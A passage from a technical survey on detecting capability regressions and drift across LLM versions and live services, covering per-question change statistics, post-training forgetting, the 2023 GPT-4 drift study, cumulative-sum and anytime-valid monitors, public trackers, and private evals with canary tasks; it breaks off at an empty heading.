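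Cacioli (2026, *Beyond the Mean*) made a similar comparison with small open models. The test had 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions, 500 each in physics, law, psychology and economics, and every model answered each question ten times. Average accuracy rose from 37.0% for Llama 3 to 38.6% for Llama 3.1, and from 44.9% for Qwen 2.5 to 47.7% for Qwen 3.

Cacioli borrowed a measure from clinical psychology, where researchers use it to decide whether a patient has really improved:

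RCI = (p_new − p_old) / S

Here p is the share of the ten answers that were correct, and S is a standard error for the difference, estimated once for each pair of models. A question counts as reliably changed if the index is above 1.96 or below −1.96. For both pairs, a change of two answers out of ten is enough to meet this criterion. That is lenient for questions of medium difficulty, because the difference has a standard error of 2.2 answers if both versions have a 50% chance of success.

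By the ratio of improved to declined questions, Llama got worse at physics (66 to 100) and Qwen got worse at law (80 to 100). In the other three subjects, each pair of versions had more improvements than declines. These ratios count questions, so they do not show how far accuracy fell.

The evidence for a decline is stronger in physics than in law. If the changed questions were spread evenly over the four subjects, Llama would have about 64 declines and 43 improvements in physics, and Qwen would have about 78 and 62 in law. If declines and improvements were equally likely, there would be at least that many declines about 3% of the time in physics and 10% in law. Checking four subjects makes it more likely that at least one shows such a result by chance, so the physics result is suggestive and the law result could easily be chance.

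Cacioli also shuffled the version labels 1,000 times. For Qwen, the 254 declines did not exceed the chance level of 299, while the 306 improvements narrowly exceeded it. The median reliable change for Qwen was nine answers out of ten, far more than random sampling would produce, so this result does not show that the declines are noise. A chance level of 299 is almost exactly what would result if each of the 560 changed questions kept the size of its change and a coin toss decided the direction. If the shuffles worked that way, they tested whether improvements or declines were more common, and the less common kind could never exceed the chance level.

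The Llama counts are inconsistent. Cacioli reports 321 improvements and 270 declines, both above a chance level of 229. But the percentages given for the full benchmark correspond to only 220 and 206, both below the chance level.

For the Llama pair, Cacioli compared these results with a single answer from each version at temperature zero. The single answers showed no change on 179 of the 425 reliably changed questions (42%). They showed a change on 329 questions, but 83 of those (25%) had not changed reliably. The abstract describes this as 25% of unchanged questions, but 83 is only about 5% of the unchanged questions. Some of the disagreement may come from the lenient threshold for a reliable change.

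### Regression toward the middle

Among questions that Llama 3 got right at most 20% of the time, 163 reliably improved and none declined. Among those it got right at least 80% of the time, 105 declined and none improved. Cacioli calls this regression toward the middle. When a model always fails a question or always gets it right, its accuracy on that question can only move toward the middle.

Luck adds to the effect. Suppose both versions have an 80% chance of getting a question right, and each answers it ten times. The old version has about an 11% chance of getting it right all ten times. When that happens, the new version has a 62% chance of getting it right eight times or fewer, and the index will show a reliable loss although nothing has changed. For the same reason, a test built only from questions that the current model answers correctly is likely to show losses after every update,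 whether or not the new model is worse.

Cacioli argues that this effect can't explain the results by subject, because it would have hurt the same subjects in both families. That is true only if the two families started with similar scores in each subject. If Llama 3 was unusually good at physics, more of its physics questions started near the top of the scale, where scores had more room to fall. A tester can remove the part of the change due to luck by using half of the old version's answers to each question to sort the questions and the other half to measure the change.

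### Predicting which answers will go wrong

If some property identified the answers that an update was likely to make worse, a customer could check only those. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for such a property in five updates to small open models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. Each model answered the items of six benchmarks once, at temperature zero.

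Sheng and Lu give negative flips as a share of the items that the old model got right, which produces higher rates than dividing by all items, as Yan and colleagues do. From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, accuracy on 3,000 MMLU-Pro questions rose by 2.1 points, but the new model missed 365 of the 1,245 questions that the old model got right. The negative flip rate is therefore 29.3% by Sheng and Lu's definition and 12.2% by that of Yan and colleagues.

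The best predictor depended on the task. On MMLU-Pro, the new model's confidence, meaning the probability it gave to its chosen option, separated right answers that the update had spoiled from those it had preserved with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.85. This requires knowing which answers the old model got right. Without that knowledge, the AUC fell to between 0.59 and 0.63, not much better than guessing. On harder mathematics and on code, measuring how much the update had changed the probability of the text often helped, though not for every update.

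The old model's low confidence only partly predicted which answers an update would spoil. It predicted them fairly well on MMLU-Pro, but on the programming test HumanEval the AUC was between 0.44 and 0.64. The HumanEval figures are rough because each update spoiled only 10 to 17 answers on that test.

Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. In the three cases they present, accuracy rose by 1.8 points, stayed the same and fell by 0.3 points. They chose the risk measure for each case after seeing the results, so a real service would probably do worse. Most of the risk measures require access to a model's internal probabilities, which customers of closed models usually lack.

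### When the model is the judge

*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* covers a narrower task, grading how well a text answers a search query on a scale from 0 to 3. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab kept the prompts fixed and changed only the model. With one prompt, the model graded the text directly. With the other, it rated how well the text answered a set of exam questions about the query, and the ratings were then converted into a grade.

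On one set of queries, the share of grades that exactly matched a human's fell from 55.8% with GPT-4o Mini to 35.6% with GPT-5 Mini when the direct prompt was used, but rose from 39.0% to 45.1% with the exam prompt. Whether the update made the model a better or worse judge therefore depended on the prompt.

The old model was right and the new model wrong on 28.0% of judgements with the direct prompt and 11.5% with the exam prompt. The 28.0% must be a share of all judgements, although Yu and colleagues describe it as a share of the old model's correct ones. Exact matches could not otherwise have fallen by more than 20 points. With the direct prompt, the new model therefore got wrong nearly half of the judgements that the old one had got right.

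The rate with the direct prompt was only 2.3% for the small update from Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Some of that may be noise. Yu and colleagues ran each Gemini Flash model three times and found that the overall score hardly changed, but individual grades may still have changed between runs.

To identify what went wrong, the researchers had Gemini 3.8 Flash compare the old and new models' written reasoning in 11,787 cases. With the direct prompt, the most common fault, at 31%, was giving too much weight to one detail of the text. With the exam prompt, the final grade contradicted the new model's own reasoning in 18% of the losses. These shares are rough because the researchers checked only 50 cases by hand and Gemini 3.8 Flash was one of the models under study.

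Losses of this kind can also distort tests of other models. Many testers use one model to grade another's answers, and if they update the grader, an unchanged model may appear to get better or worse. They can avoid this by grading the old and new answers with the same version of the grader.

### Forgetting during post-training

Post-training is one reason a new version may lose a skill. In this stage, developers take a model that has already learned from a huge body of text and train it further to follow instructions, reason at length or work in a particular field. The model can forget some of what it knew. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) point out that remembering one US president does not make up for forgetting another, so in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* they measured forgetting item by item in nearly 30 combinations of open models and training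 methods.

Multiple-choice questions complicate the count, because a lucky guess that later becomes a wrong guess looks like forgetting. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among k options. If its accuracy is a, the share of questions it gets right by luck is (1 − a)/(k − 1). They then estimate the share of items that chance alone would turn from right to wrong as

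(1 − a_old)/(k − 1) × (1 − a_new)

and subtract it from the observed share. If accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70%, the correction is 2 points. It is probably too small. It assumes that the new model gets these questions wrong at its average rate of 30%, but a model that is still guessing would get them wrong 75% of the time, and the correction would be 5 points.

Forgetting was mostly low to moderate. It was higher on questions about culture and general knowledge, while performance in mathematics and logic often improved. Some of the apparent forgetting was a failure to follow the required format. For example, some models trained on code put their answers inside a program, where the marking software had trouble finding them.

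In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) trained seven open models on legal or medical material and tested them with 28 benchmarks that covered more than factual knowledge. After legal training, a Qwen model with 80 billion parameters scored 0.4% higher on MMLU-Pro and 0.7% higher on IFEval, a test of following instructions. But its score for working in several languages fell by 16.4%, a loss that a developer who checked only the first two benchmarks would have missed.

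Training on example answers lowered scores by 12.7% on average, while training on pairs of better and worse answers lowered them by 2.7% under matched conditions. Replacing the legal material with general training data did not consistently reduce the losses, so specialisation was not the main cause. Thede and colleagues count shorter answers and less formatting as forgetting, though some users would welcome both.

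The two studies disagree about size. Harmon and colleagues usually found less forgetting in larger models, while Thede and colleagues found no consistent pattern.

It is also unclear how much forgetting developers could avoid. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that a model forgets much less if its further training includes text like its original training data, which the model can generate itself. Most of those experiments used models with no more than 46 million parameters. Thede and colleagues tried other remedies, such as blending the new weights with the old ones, and found that whatever reduced forgetting also reduced the gains in law. All these experiments used open models, so they show that post-training can cause selective losses, but not that it caused the ones in GPT-5.5.

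### From public benchmarks to a user's own work

Based on these comparisons, an update that raises the average score will very likely also make some previously correct answers wrong. The comparisons are much less useful for predicting which of a particular user's tasks will get worse. Cacioli found almost no correlation (0.11) between the questions that changed in Llama and those that changed in Qwen, so experience with one model family is little help in predicting what will change in another.

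The losses also depend on the prompt and the marking rule, and a user's prompts and marking rules are unlikely to match a benchmark's. Xu and Wu tested single questions with no tools or follow-up, although the data company Toloka has compared GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 on 711 business workflows. In the small trial by Chishti and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra metadata, and Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 changed the type of error their code raised. Either change could break a program that relied on the old behaviour, but few benchmarks would count it as a mistake.

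Some failures occur before the new model processes a request. *When the Model Retires* (2026) examined what happened to open-source applications when providers shut down the models they used. Some replacement models rejected settings that the old ones had accepted, such as a limit on answer length, so changing the model's name was not enough to restore the service. In 14 of 180 migrations that the researchers checked by hand, the application hid the error from its users. For example, one feature for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

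## Scoring live services over time

When a provider changes the model behind a live service, customers often can't run the old and new versions side by side. They can then compare the new version only with scores and answers someone saved before the change. To detect drift (a change over time in what a service returns under the same model name), a tester has to keep scoring the service and compare each result with earlier ones.

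### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known study of drift, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on four tasks: identifying prime numbers, answering sensitive questions, writing code and solving visual puzzles. On 500 questions about primes, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. LeetCode, a programming practice site, accepted 52% of GPT-4's March answers to 50 easy problems and 10% of its June answers.

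OpenAI offered both versions of each model as dated snapshots, so the study compared two versions rather than tracking one service continuously. Many readers still took it as proof that ChatGPT was getting worse. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou thought it very difficult to say whether either model was getting better or worse in general. OpenAI had acknowledged that, although most of its measures had improved, "there may be some tasks where the performance gets worse".

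### A changed default answer

In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) pointed out that all 500 numbers in the prime-number test were prime, so the right answer was always yes. They gave the same models 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes. GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" in March and "composite" in June, while GPT-3.5 switched the other way. On a test of only primes, a switch like GPT-4's takes the score from nearly perfect to nearly zero, even if the model was guessing both times.

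In a revised version of the paper, Chen and colleagues added 500 composite numbers to the test. On this expanded test, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1% by its June version, about the same as random guessing. That version called 98.7% of the numbers composite (the paper gives 99.7%, but the two components of that figure add up to 98.7%).

Narayanan and Kapoor had concluded that all the models were equally bad at the task, which is hard to reconcile with a score of 84%. The choice of composites probably explains the difference. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from the composites between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two-thirds of those end in an even digit or a 5. A model that called those numbers composite and all others prime would score about 84% on the revised test. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded numbers with factors below 30 to prevent such shortcuts. The March version's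 published answers fit this explanation, since it correctly rejected 16450 and 9175 but miscalculated when dividing 4323 by 3.

Even so, when the prompt asked the March version to think step by step, it wrote out its reasoning and scored 24 points higher than without that instruction. The June version usually replied with a single word despite the instruction, so its score barely changed. The same pattern appeared when GPT-4 had to count the "happy numbers", a class defined by simple arithmetic on the digits, in a given range. Between March and June, its accuracy with the instruction fell from 83.6% to 35.2%, while its accuracy without it rose from 27.0% to 32.0%.

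The code result depended on formatting. The June version put its programs inside markers that chat windows use to display code, and LeetCode could not run programs that contained them. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the June version passed more problems than the March one. The table shows some of GPT-4's results from the revised paper.

| Measure | March 2023 | June 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
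| Prime or composite, correct | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Happy numbers, correct | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Code accepted as written | 52.0% | 10.0% |
| Code accepted without the extra text | 52.0% | 70.0% |
| Opinion-survey questions answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Multi-step questions answered through a search agent | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| US medical exam, correct | 86.6% | 82.4% |

The large changes in behaviour remain even if the criticism is right, and some of them matter to users. A program that runs GPT-4's code directly would have broken in June, and a pollster would have lost most of the model's answers. The search agent's very low score in March was also partly a formatting problem, because its software could not read some correct replies.

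The medical exam result is the closest to an ordinary loss of correct answers. GPT-4's score fell by 4.2 points, and 12.2% of its answers changed. A paired test would need about 430 questions to detect a drop of that size 80% of the time, by the earlier sample-size formula.

In interpreting the study, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguished capability, which a model acquires in pretraining, from behaviour, which later fine-tuning adjusts. They saw no evidence of lost capability. That is a fair reading of the prime and code results, but it is too strong to say in general that fine-tuning changes only behaviour. The experiments on forgetting described earlier showed that further training can also lower a model's scores on things it once knew.

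They agreed that users can suffer either way, since a prompt that took weeks to perfect may stop working. In slides from that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) said the change meant that users needed slightly different prompts to bring out the same abilities. The programmer Simon Willison was also sceptical that GPT-4 had got worse, and thought users were noticing more flaws as the novelty wore off. But Willison (2023) suggested that OpenAI's failure to publish release notes might matter more.

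### Other comparisons over time

Other studies have found smaller or narrower changes. Chen and colleagues cite ChatLog, which automatically recorded ChatGPT's replies over time and found that performance on common benchmarks mostly shifted by less than 5%. This suggests that the prime-number result is not typical, since it came from a task where one change in the model's behavior could affect every answer.

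*Global-Liar* (2024) tested several GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions on whether factual statements were true. It compared results on statements about events before September 2021, when the models' training data ended, with results on 300 statements about later events. All the versions did worse on the later statements. The June version of GPT-4, the newest in the study, had the steepest fall and did worse than most of its predecessors. The models also gave more "unclear" verdicts on the later statements, so some of the fall may reflect reasonable caution about events missing from their training data.

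*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) scored successive models on nine qualities of their behavior in conversation. Most model families improved steadily, but GPT-5's score for advice restraint fell by 2.44 points, and the aggregate trend did not show the loss. The 95% interval for the drop was 1.67 to 3.17, based on only 30 scenarios. GPT-5.4 later recovered 1.71 points.

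### Why daily tests soon raise a false alarm

All these studies compare a few dates. Daily monitoring, like checking many slices, adds another chance of a false alarm with each test. With independent daily tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 51% after two weeks, 79% after 30 days and 99% after 90 days, even if nothing has changed. Monitoring 75 scores this way would produce nearly four false alarms a day on average.

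Pooling all the data collected so far and testing the total each day makes the chance of a false alarm grow more slowly than testing each day's data separately, because the tests share data. The chance still rises with each test, however. Ten evenly spaced tests of a growing sample, each at the 5% level, give about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm.

The Bonferroni correction can limit false alarms over a fixed period. For a year of daily tests, it lowers the significance threshold for each test from 5% to about 0.014%. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, a comparison of several detectors under continuous monitoring, found that the correction reduced false alarms but often made the detectors miss more real changes.

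Testing each day separately also wastes information. A score three points low on one day means little if the score normally varies that much. If it is three points low on most days for two weeks, something has probably changed, although no single day's score would show it.

### Adding up small shortfalls

Cumulative-sum detectors keep a running total of these shortfalls. One of them is the Page-Hinkley rule, which AI Stupid Level, a public website that tracks about two dozen models, applies to its daily results. AI Stupid Level's *How we test AI models and detect drift* gives the formula and the constants:

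mₜ = mₜ₋₁ + (x̄ₜ − xₜ − δ)

Here xₜ is the score on day t, x̄ₜ is the average score since the detector last restarted, and δ is a small tolerance. The detector raises an alarm when the total mₜ is more than λ above its lowest value so far. On ordinary days the shortfall averages zero, so subtracting δ makes the total drift downwards. After a real loss, the total rises day after day.

The site publishes scores from 0 to 100, but the detector uses a scale from 0 to 1. The tolerance of 0.01 is therefore one point, and the threshold of 0.30 is a total of 30 points. If a model's score falls by six points and stays there, each day adds about 0.06 − 0.01 = 0.05 to the total. The total reaches 0.30 after six days and passes the threshold on the seventh.

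In practice the average also falls as it takes in the low scores, so each day adds slightly less than the last. With 30 days of history before the loss and no random variation, the alarm still goes off on day seven. With only ten days of history, the minimum the site requires, it takes nine or ten days. A three-point loss at that stage might never trigger the alarm, because the total would peak at little more than 0.1 before the average caught up with the lower scores. The detector restarts after every alarm and every change to the tests, so it is least sensitive just after these restarts.

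AI Stupid Level tested the rule on simulated daily scores with different amounts of random noise. For each size of drop, the table gives the share of losses detected within 30 days and the median detection delay.

| Standard deviation of daily scores | 3-point drop | 5-point drop | 8-point drop | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 points | 91%, 18 days | 100%, 8 days | 100%, 4 days | None in 44,000 days |
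| 3 points | 88%, 15 days | 100%, 7 days | 100%, 4 days | One per 4,400 days |
| 5 points | 84%, 11 days | 98%, 5 days | 99%, 3 days | One per 180 days |

In the middle row, Page-Hinkley detects a lasting five-point loss in one week, with one false alarm in 4,400 days. A tester could instead raise an alarm whenever a single day's score fell too far below a known baseline. To match that false alarm rate, the tester would have to ignore any drop smaller than about 10.5 points, and would take about three weeks to detect the same loss.

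Delays get shorter as noise increases because random dips in the score have often already raised the total when the real loss begins. The same dips cause the extra false alarms in the bottom row. AI Stupid Level uses a stricter rule for its tool-use scores because they have a median daily standard deviation of 3.9 points. To trigger an alarm, the total must stay above 0.50 for three consecutive days. It estimates that this reduces tool-use false alarms across all its models from about two a month to one every three or four months. But the detector then catches fewer than half of three-point losses within 30 days and takes a median of 15 days to catch a five-point loss.

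### Tests that are valid whenever the tester stops

A cumulative-sum detector rarely raises false alarms, but it will eventually raise one if it runs long enough. Other methods limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the tester looks. *Testing SLO-type properties with the confidence sequence method* (2018) describes software that checks whether a system meets a target such as "this works 98% of the time". The software lets the tester stop at any point while keeping the false alarm rate below a chosen limit. GLIDE's *Monitoring a deployed system for drift* presents a similar tool that raises an alarm when there is enough evidence that an AI service's quality has crossed a preset limit.

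In a simple version, the tester bets that answers will flip from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. The tester starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 each time an answer goes from right to wrong, and multiplies it by 0.5 each time one goes from wrong to right. If both kinds of flip are equally likely, the stake stays the same on average, and by a standard result in probability, the chance of its ever reaching 20 is at most one in 20. The tester can therefore check after every flip and report a capability loss as soon as the stake reaches 20, while keeping the false alarm rate at or below 5%.

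This freedom makes the test less sensitive. It needs eight losses in a row to trigger an alarm, which raise the stake to 25.6, while an exact test with the number of flips fixed in advance at five needs only five losses. The 15 losses and five gains in the earlier tax-law example leave the stake at 13.7, so they trigger an alarm only if the stake passed 20 along the way.

The bet also assumes that each flip comes from a new comparison. If a tester compares each day's answers with the same saved answers, an item that the old service got right by luck can count as a loss repeatedly. The tester can avoid this by using new questions or by collecting fresh answers from a pinned version, which the provider says it will keep unchanged.

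The bet reacts slowly after a long quiet period. After 50 losses and 50 gains, the stake is less than one millionth, and it would take 43 losses in a row to raise it to 20. Page-Hinkley avoids this by measuring from the lowest point its total has reached. It therefore seems the better choice for monitoring a service for years, while a test that is valid at any time suits a question with a clear starting point, such as whether yesterday's update caused harm.

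### One tracker's record

GLIDE's *Scientific Validity of PPI Mean Monitoring* evaluates a monitor by its false alarm rate, power and speed. AI Stupid Level publishes all three, so it is unusually easy to assess.

It runs three suites of tests. The coding suite has seven Python tasks, mostly repairs to small projects, and each model attempts every task seven times every four hours. The reasoning suite has four long working sessions a day, and the tool-use suite has nine daily tasks on a real computer system. Coding makes up 50% of the combined score and the other two suites 25% each, but each suite has its own detector, so a gain in coding can't hide a loss in tool use.

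Daily detectors are too slow to catch a sudden collapse, so the site also runs an hourly probe of two small fixed tasks. It compares the last six hours and the last 24 hours with the previous week, using Welch's t-test, a standard comparison of two averages. It reports an incident only if the score has fallen by at least 12 points and the p-value is below 0.01. AI Stupid Level's *AI drift detection & LLM degradation monitoring* describes a replay test that inserted a score drop from 100 to 50 into past data. The hourly probe caught it all 22 times, with a median delay of four hours. However, a drop that large is easy to detect, and the result doesn't show how well the probe detects a 12-point fall.

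The site's older alarms were much less reliable. Until 13 September 2026, the hourly probe reported an incident whenever the average fell by 10% over 24 hours, without a significance test, and it cut answers off at 500 tokens. Another detector mixed scores from suites with different scales. After an audit, AI Stupid Level withdrew 492 incidents. Claims that a model had got worse may reflect only noise if they were based on those alarms.

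The new detectors have been active only since early October 2026. On 8 November, all 75 of them (three for each of 25 models) had enough history to raise an alarm, and none showed one. This fits the low false alarm rates in the simulations, but it doesn't test whether the detectors would catch a real loss in a live service.

AI Stupid Level also has a commercial interest in the subject, because worry about drift could bring customers to its Smart Router. The router sends requests to different models and, by default, ranks models with an open alarm behind the others. However, AI Stupid Level says no AI vendor funds it, and withdrawing 492 incidents did little to serve its commercial interest. It also publishes its rules in enough detail for others to check the simulations.

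The site's more important limits are in what it measures. All the tests are in English and all the coding tasks are in Python, so a loss in tax law or Swahili would go unnoticed. When a provider declines a task, the site leaves it out of the score instead of counting it as a failure, so a new refusal rule could remove a model's hardest tasks without lowering its score. The site does show how many tasks each model attempted, which someone looking for selective degradation should watch as closely as the score.

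AI Stupid Level keeps its tasks private because, it says, providers optimised for them when they were public, but its *ASL Public Benchmark Methodology* (2026) warns that no single precaution rules out a provider recognising the tests. AI Stupid Level also records the build identifiers that some providers return. Neither a new identifier nor an alarm from log probability tracking proves that the model's weights changed or that the change caused a drop in the score.

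### Trackers of coding agents

AI Stupid Level calls models through their APIs, so it can't detect a fault in the app or coding tool built around a model. MarginLab tests the tool itself. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, it runs 50 software engineering tasks from SWE-Bench-Pro in Anthropic's Claude Code every day and also reports weekly and monthly totals.

With 50 tasks a day and a pass rate of 54%, the usual 95% margin of error is about 14 points for one day and five points for a week of 350 attempts. The actual day-to-day noise should be somewhat smaller if the tasks stay the same, because their difficulty does not vary. On the forum Hacker News, MarginLab's maker agreed that the daily intervals were too wide to be very useful and said that the weekly figures were more sensitive. Each daily run would cost $100 to $150 at API prices, so MarginLab used a $200-a-month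 subscription instead.

In January 2026, a MarginLab alert prompted a discussion on Hacker News. A member of the Claude Code team replied that a fault in the software around the model had appeared on 26 January and the company had reversed it on 28 January. The timing suggests the tracker may have detected a real problem, but it does not prove the fault caused the score drop.

In the same discussion, a co-creator of SWE-bench criticised the small sample and recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day, partly because overloaded servers can affect the results. At MarginLab's prices, five runs a day would cost $3,000 to $4,500. Another participant objected that a tracker should count losses caused by overloaded servers, since customers experience them too. That seems right for monitoring the service, but not for finding out whether the model itself has changed.

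A similar tracker, described in Brown's *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days*, illustrates the problem of repeated significance testing. Its baseline is the median of the first 14 days after each release, which for Claude Code rose from about 54% with Opus 4.6 to 65% with Opus 4.7. Brown reported that the latest day's score was 52%, significantly below the baseline at the 5% level, and concluded that the service was drifting down. But if nothing had changed, 95 daily tests at that level would produce about five false alarms. Brown says the decline lasted about a week, which would be stronger evidence, but gives a significance result only for the latest day. Like AI Stupid Level, Brown sells a service that routes requests among models.

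### BridgeMind's claim about Claude Opus 4.6

Even a large drop in score doesn't show that a model got worse if the test has changed. On 12 April 2026, BridgeMind, which runs the BridgeBench benchmark, announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had been "nerfed", gamers' slang for deliberately weakened. According to VentureBeat's *Is Anthropic nerfing Claude?*, the model's accuracy on BridgeBench's hallucination test had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%, and its rank from second to tenth. The announcement spread widely among users who already suspected Anthropic of making Claude worse to save money.

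Paul Calcraft, an independent software and AI researcher, pointed out that the first run covered six tasks and the second run covered 30. On the six shared tasks, the score fell only from 87.6% to 85.4%. *Viral BridgeBench Post Claims Claude Opus 4.6 Was 'Nerfed'* (Okoth, 2026) quotes Calcraft's objection that most of this drop came from a single fabrication, in a test that BridgeMind had not repeated.

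If the first run had only six tasks, Calcraft's score for those tasks should match the 83.3% that BridgeMind reported, but it is 87.6%. The two may have used different measures of accuracy. If Calcraft's figures are on the same scale as the 68.3%, Opus 4.6 averaged about 64% on the 24 new tasks. The 2.2-point fall on the shared tasks would then lower the 30-task score by only 0.4 points. Nearly all of the reported 15-point drop would come from adding harder tasks, which changes the weights that the formula for an aggregate score assumes are fixed.

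BridgeMind's test was therefore no evidence that Opus 4.6 had got worse, and six shared tasks, run once, were too little to show that it had stayed the same. Anthropic later traced users' complaints to three problems in its coding products.

An early draft of *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* reported that Claude Opus 4.7 had lost 0.629 points on advice restraint compared with Opus 4.6, but the two models had only four scenarios in common. On matched scenarios, Opus 4.7 scored higher than Opus 4.6.

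## Private evals and canary tasks kept by users

The public trackers described above don't test tax law, so a tax firm needs its own private eval, a test set that its owner keeps unpublished. The statistics are the same as for a public benchmark, but the owner picks the tasks and usually has far fewer of them.

### Choosing tasks and keeping records

The obvious source of tasks is work the user has already given to a model. In *My benchmark for large language models*, Carlini (2024) released nearly 100 tests from his own chat history, such as rewriting a Python function in faster C or turning English sentences into database queries. Most of the tests run the model's code and check what it does, so grading doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. He calls it "a benchmark for me" and says it is not a good measure of general ability. Edward Yang (ezyang, 2025) recommends the same approach to other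 programmers because running such a set on a new model costs a few dollars and helps them decide whether to switch.

When a real task had no single right answer, Carlini wrote a question that captured the essence of the task and that a program could mark. A tax firm might ask for the amount of tax due instead of a letter to the client. The firm then has to keep the marking rule fixed, or mark the old answers again if it changes the rule.

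That is possible only if the firm has saved every raw answer. Xu and Wu published theirs with the settings of each request, the time, the number of tokens and the model identifier the service returned.

In *AI Shrinkflation*, asadani (2026) advises engineers to set the reasoning effort themselves rather than rely on the provider's default. Fixing the effort makes runs comparable, but a test that always requested high effort would have missed Anthropic's change of the Claude Code default from high to medium in March 2026. A firm can run its tasks once with every setting fixed and once through the app and defaults its staff use. If only the second score falls, the cause is probably the app or its defaults.

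An old pinned version makes a good control if the firm alternates test runs between it and the new version. If both get worse at once, the likely causes are the firm's test software or the provider's servers. Once the provider retires the old version, an open model on the firm's own machine can still expose faults in the test software.

### What 20 tasks can show

Suppose a firm has 20 tasks. The old version of a model passes 18, and the new one passes 15 of those 18 and no others. McNemar's exact test gives a one-sided p-value of 0.125 for three losses and no gains. With no gains, the p-value falls below 5% at five losses, or at four with the mid-p version of the test.

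A test this small misses most moderate losses. If an update gives each of the 18 passing tasks a 15% chance of failing, five or more will fail only about 12% of the time. If the chance of failing is 40%, five or more will fail about 91% of the time.

Running each task several times makes a widespread loss much easier to detect. Suppose the chance of passing falls from 90% to 75% on every task. The expected drop is about 1.3 standard errors with one run of each task per version, and about four with ten runs. To test whether a drop could be due to chance, the firm computes the change in pass rate for each task, then randomly flips the signs of these changes many times. The p-value is the share of random flips that give an average drop at least as large as the observed one.

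Repeating the tasks helps less when the damage falls on only a few of them. If three tasks each go from ten passes to ten failures and the other 17 don't change, the p-value across tasks stays at 0.125 however many runs the firm adds. Those three tasks have almost certainly broken, because the probability of 10 passes and 10 failures splitting so cleanly between the two versions by chance is about 1 in 185,000 for each task. The firm knows that the new version fails three of its jobs, but not whether it is worse at tax law in general. If the firm runs these jobs every day, the three failures are reason enough to delay the update.

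Before seeing any results, the firm should write down its rule for raising an alarm, including the smallest loss that would make it stay with the old version. Otherwise it will be tempted to focus on whichever task or subject looks worst.

### Canary tasks

Running the full set every day would cost too much, so it makes sense to save it for version changes and run a few canary tasks daily. These are small, fixed tasks that a program can grade and that the current service almost always passes. Failures on them are a reason to run the full set early.

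For example, a firm might run ten canary tasks a day that each pass 98% of the time, and set an alarm to go off when three or more fail on the same day. If the failures are independent, a false alarm occurs about once in three years. If each task's pass rate falls to 80%, the alarm goes off after about three days on average, and if it falls to 90%, after about two weeks. Setting the alarm at two failures would detect a drop sooner but cause a false alarm about every two months. A network fault can make all ten tasks fail together, so the firm should record request errors separately from wrong answers.

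The firm should estimate the normal pass rate from fresh runs made after it has chosen the tasks, because some tasks will have passed by luck during selection.

Easy tasks detect a collapse well but a small loss poorly, because a model can lose some skill and still pass them. The full set therefore needs tasks that the model passes only some of the time. These become scarce as models improve. In Xu and Wu's screening, 70% of a set of hard olympiad problems qualified, but only 27% of the questions in GPQA Diamond, a science test, did.

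A saturated task, one that the model always passes, can't show any gain. The owner can replace it with a harder task but has to run both model versions on the new task before comparing them. BridgeMind's false alarm about Claude Opus 4.6 came from comparing scores on different sets of tasks.

### How private a private test is

A prompt stops being wholly private once its owner sends it to a provider. The contract and account settings determine what the provider may keep or use for training. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, posting on Hacker News as bcherny, told users that filing a bug report lets Anthropic's staff see the conversation. A firm that reports a failed test this way should assume the task is no longer secret and write a replacement. It can still keep the answer key on its own machines, since the model never needs it.

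Publishing a test exposes it much further. Carlini put his on GitHub and says he doesn't care whether a model has memorised an answer, as long as it is right. That is reasonable for someone who wants those particular answers, but it is a problem for detecting regressions, because a new version that has memorised the published tasks could pass them all while getting worse at similar ones.

The best-known personal test is Simon Willison's, in which he asks each new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle as an SVG, an image written in code. He calls it a "deeply unscientific benchmark" (Willison, 2026). If a lab trained a model for this task, he argues in *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?* (Willison, 2025), it would get caught because he would ask for other animals on other vehicles and see worse drawings.

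For *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, Castillo (2026) combined eight animals with six vehicles, had seven models draw each combination three times, and had another model score the 1,008 images from 1 to 5. Pelicans on bicycles ranked 42nd of the 48 combinations. After he adjusted for how hard each combination is to draw, no lab did significantly better on pelicans on bicycles than on its other drawings of pelicans or bicycles.

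This is decent evidence against blatant cheating, but the margins of error were about 0.6 points, so a modest boost could have gone unnoticed. The adjustment also compares each lab with the average lab, so it would hide a boost that all seven shared, though the low ranking makes that unlikely. And, as Castillo acknowledges, a lab that trained on SVG drawing in general would improve on all 48 combinations.

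The same method suits a private eval. For each important task, the owner can keep a few variants that need the same skill but differ in the details, and send some of them to the provider only rarely. If scores on the familiar task hold steady while scores on the variants fall, the owner should rely on the variants' scores.

### Toloka's 711 workflows

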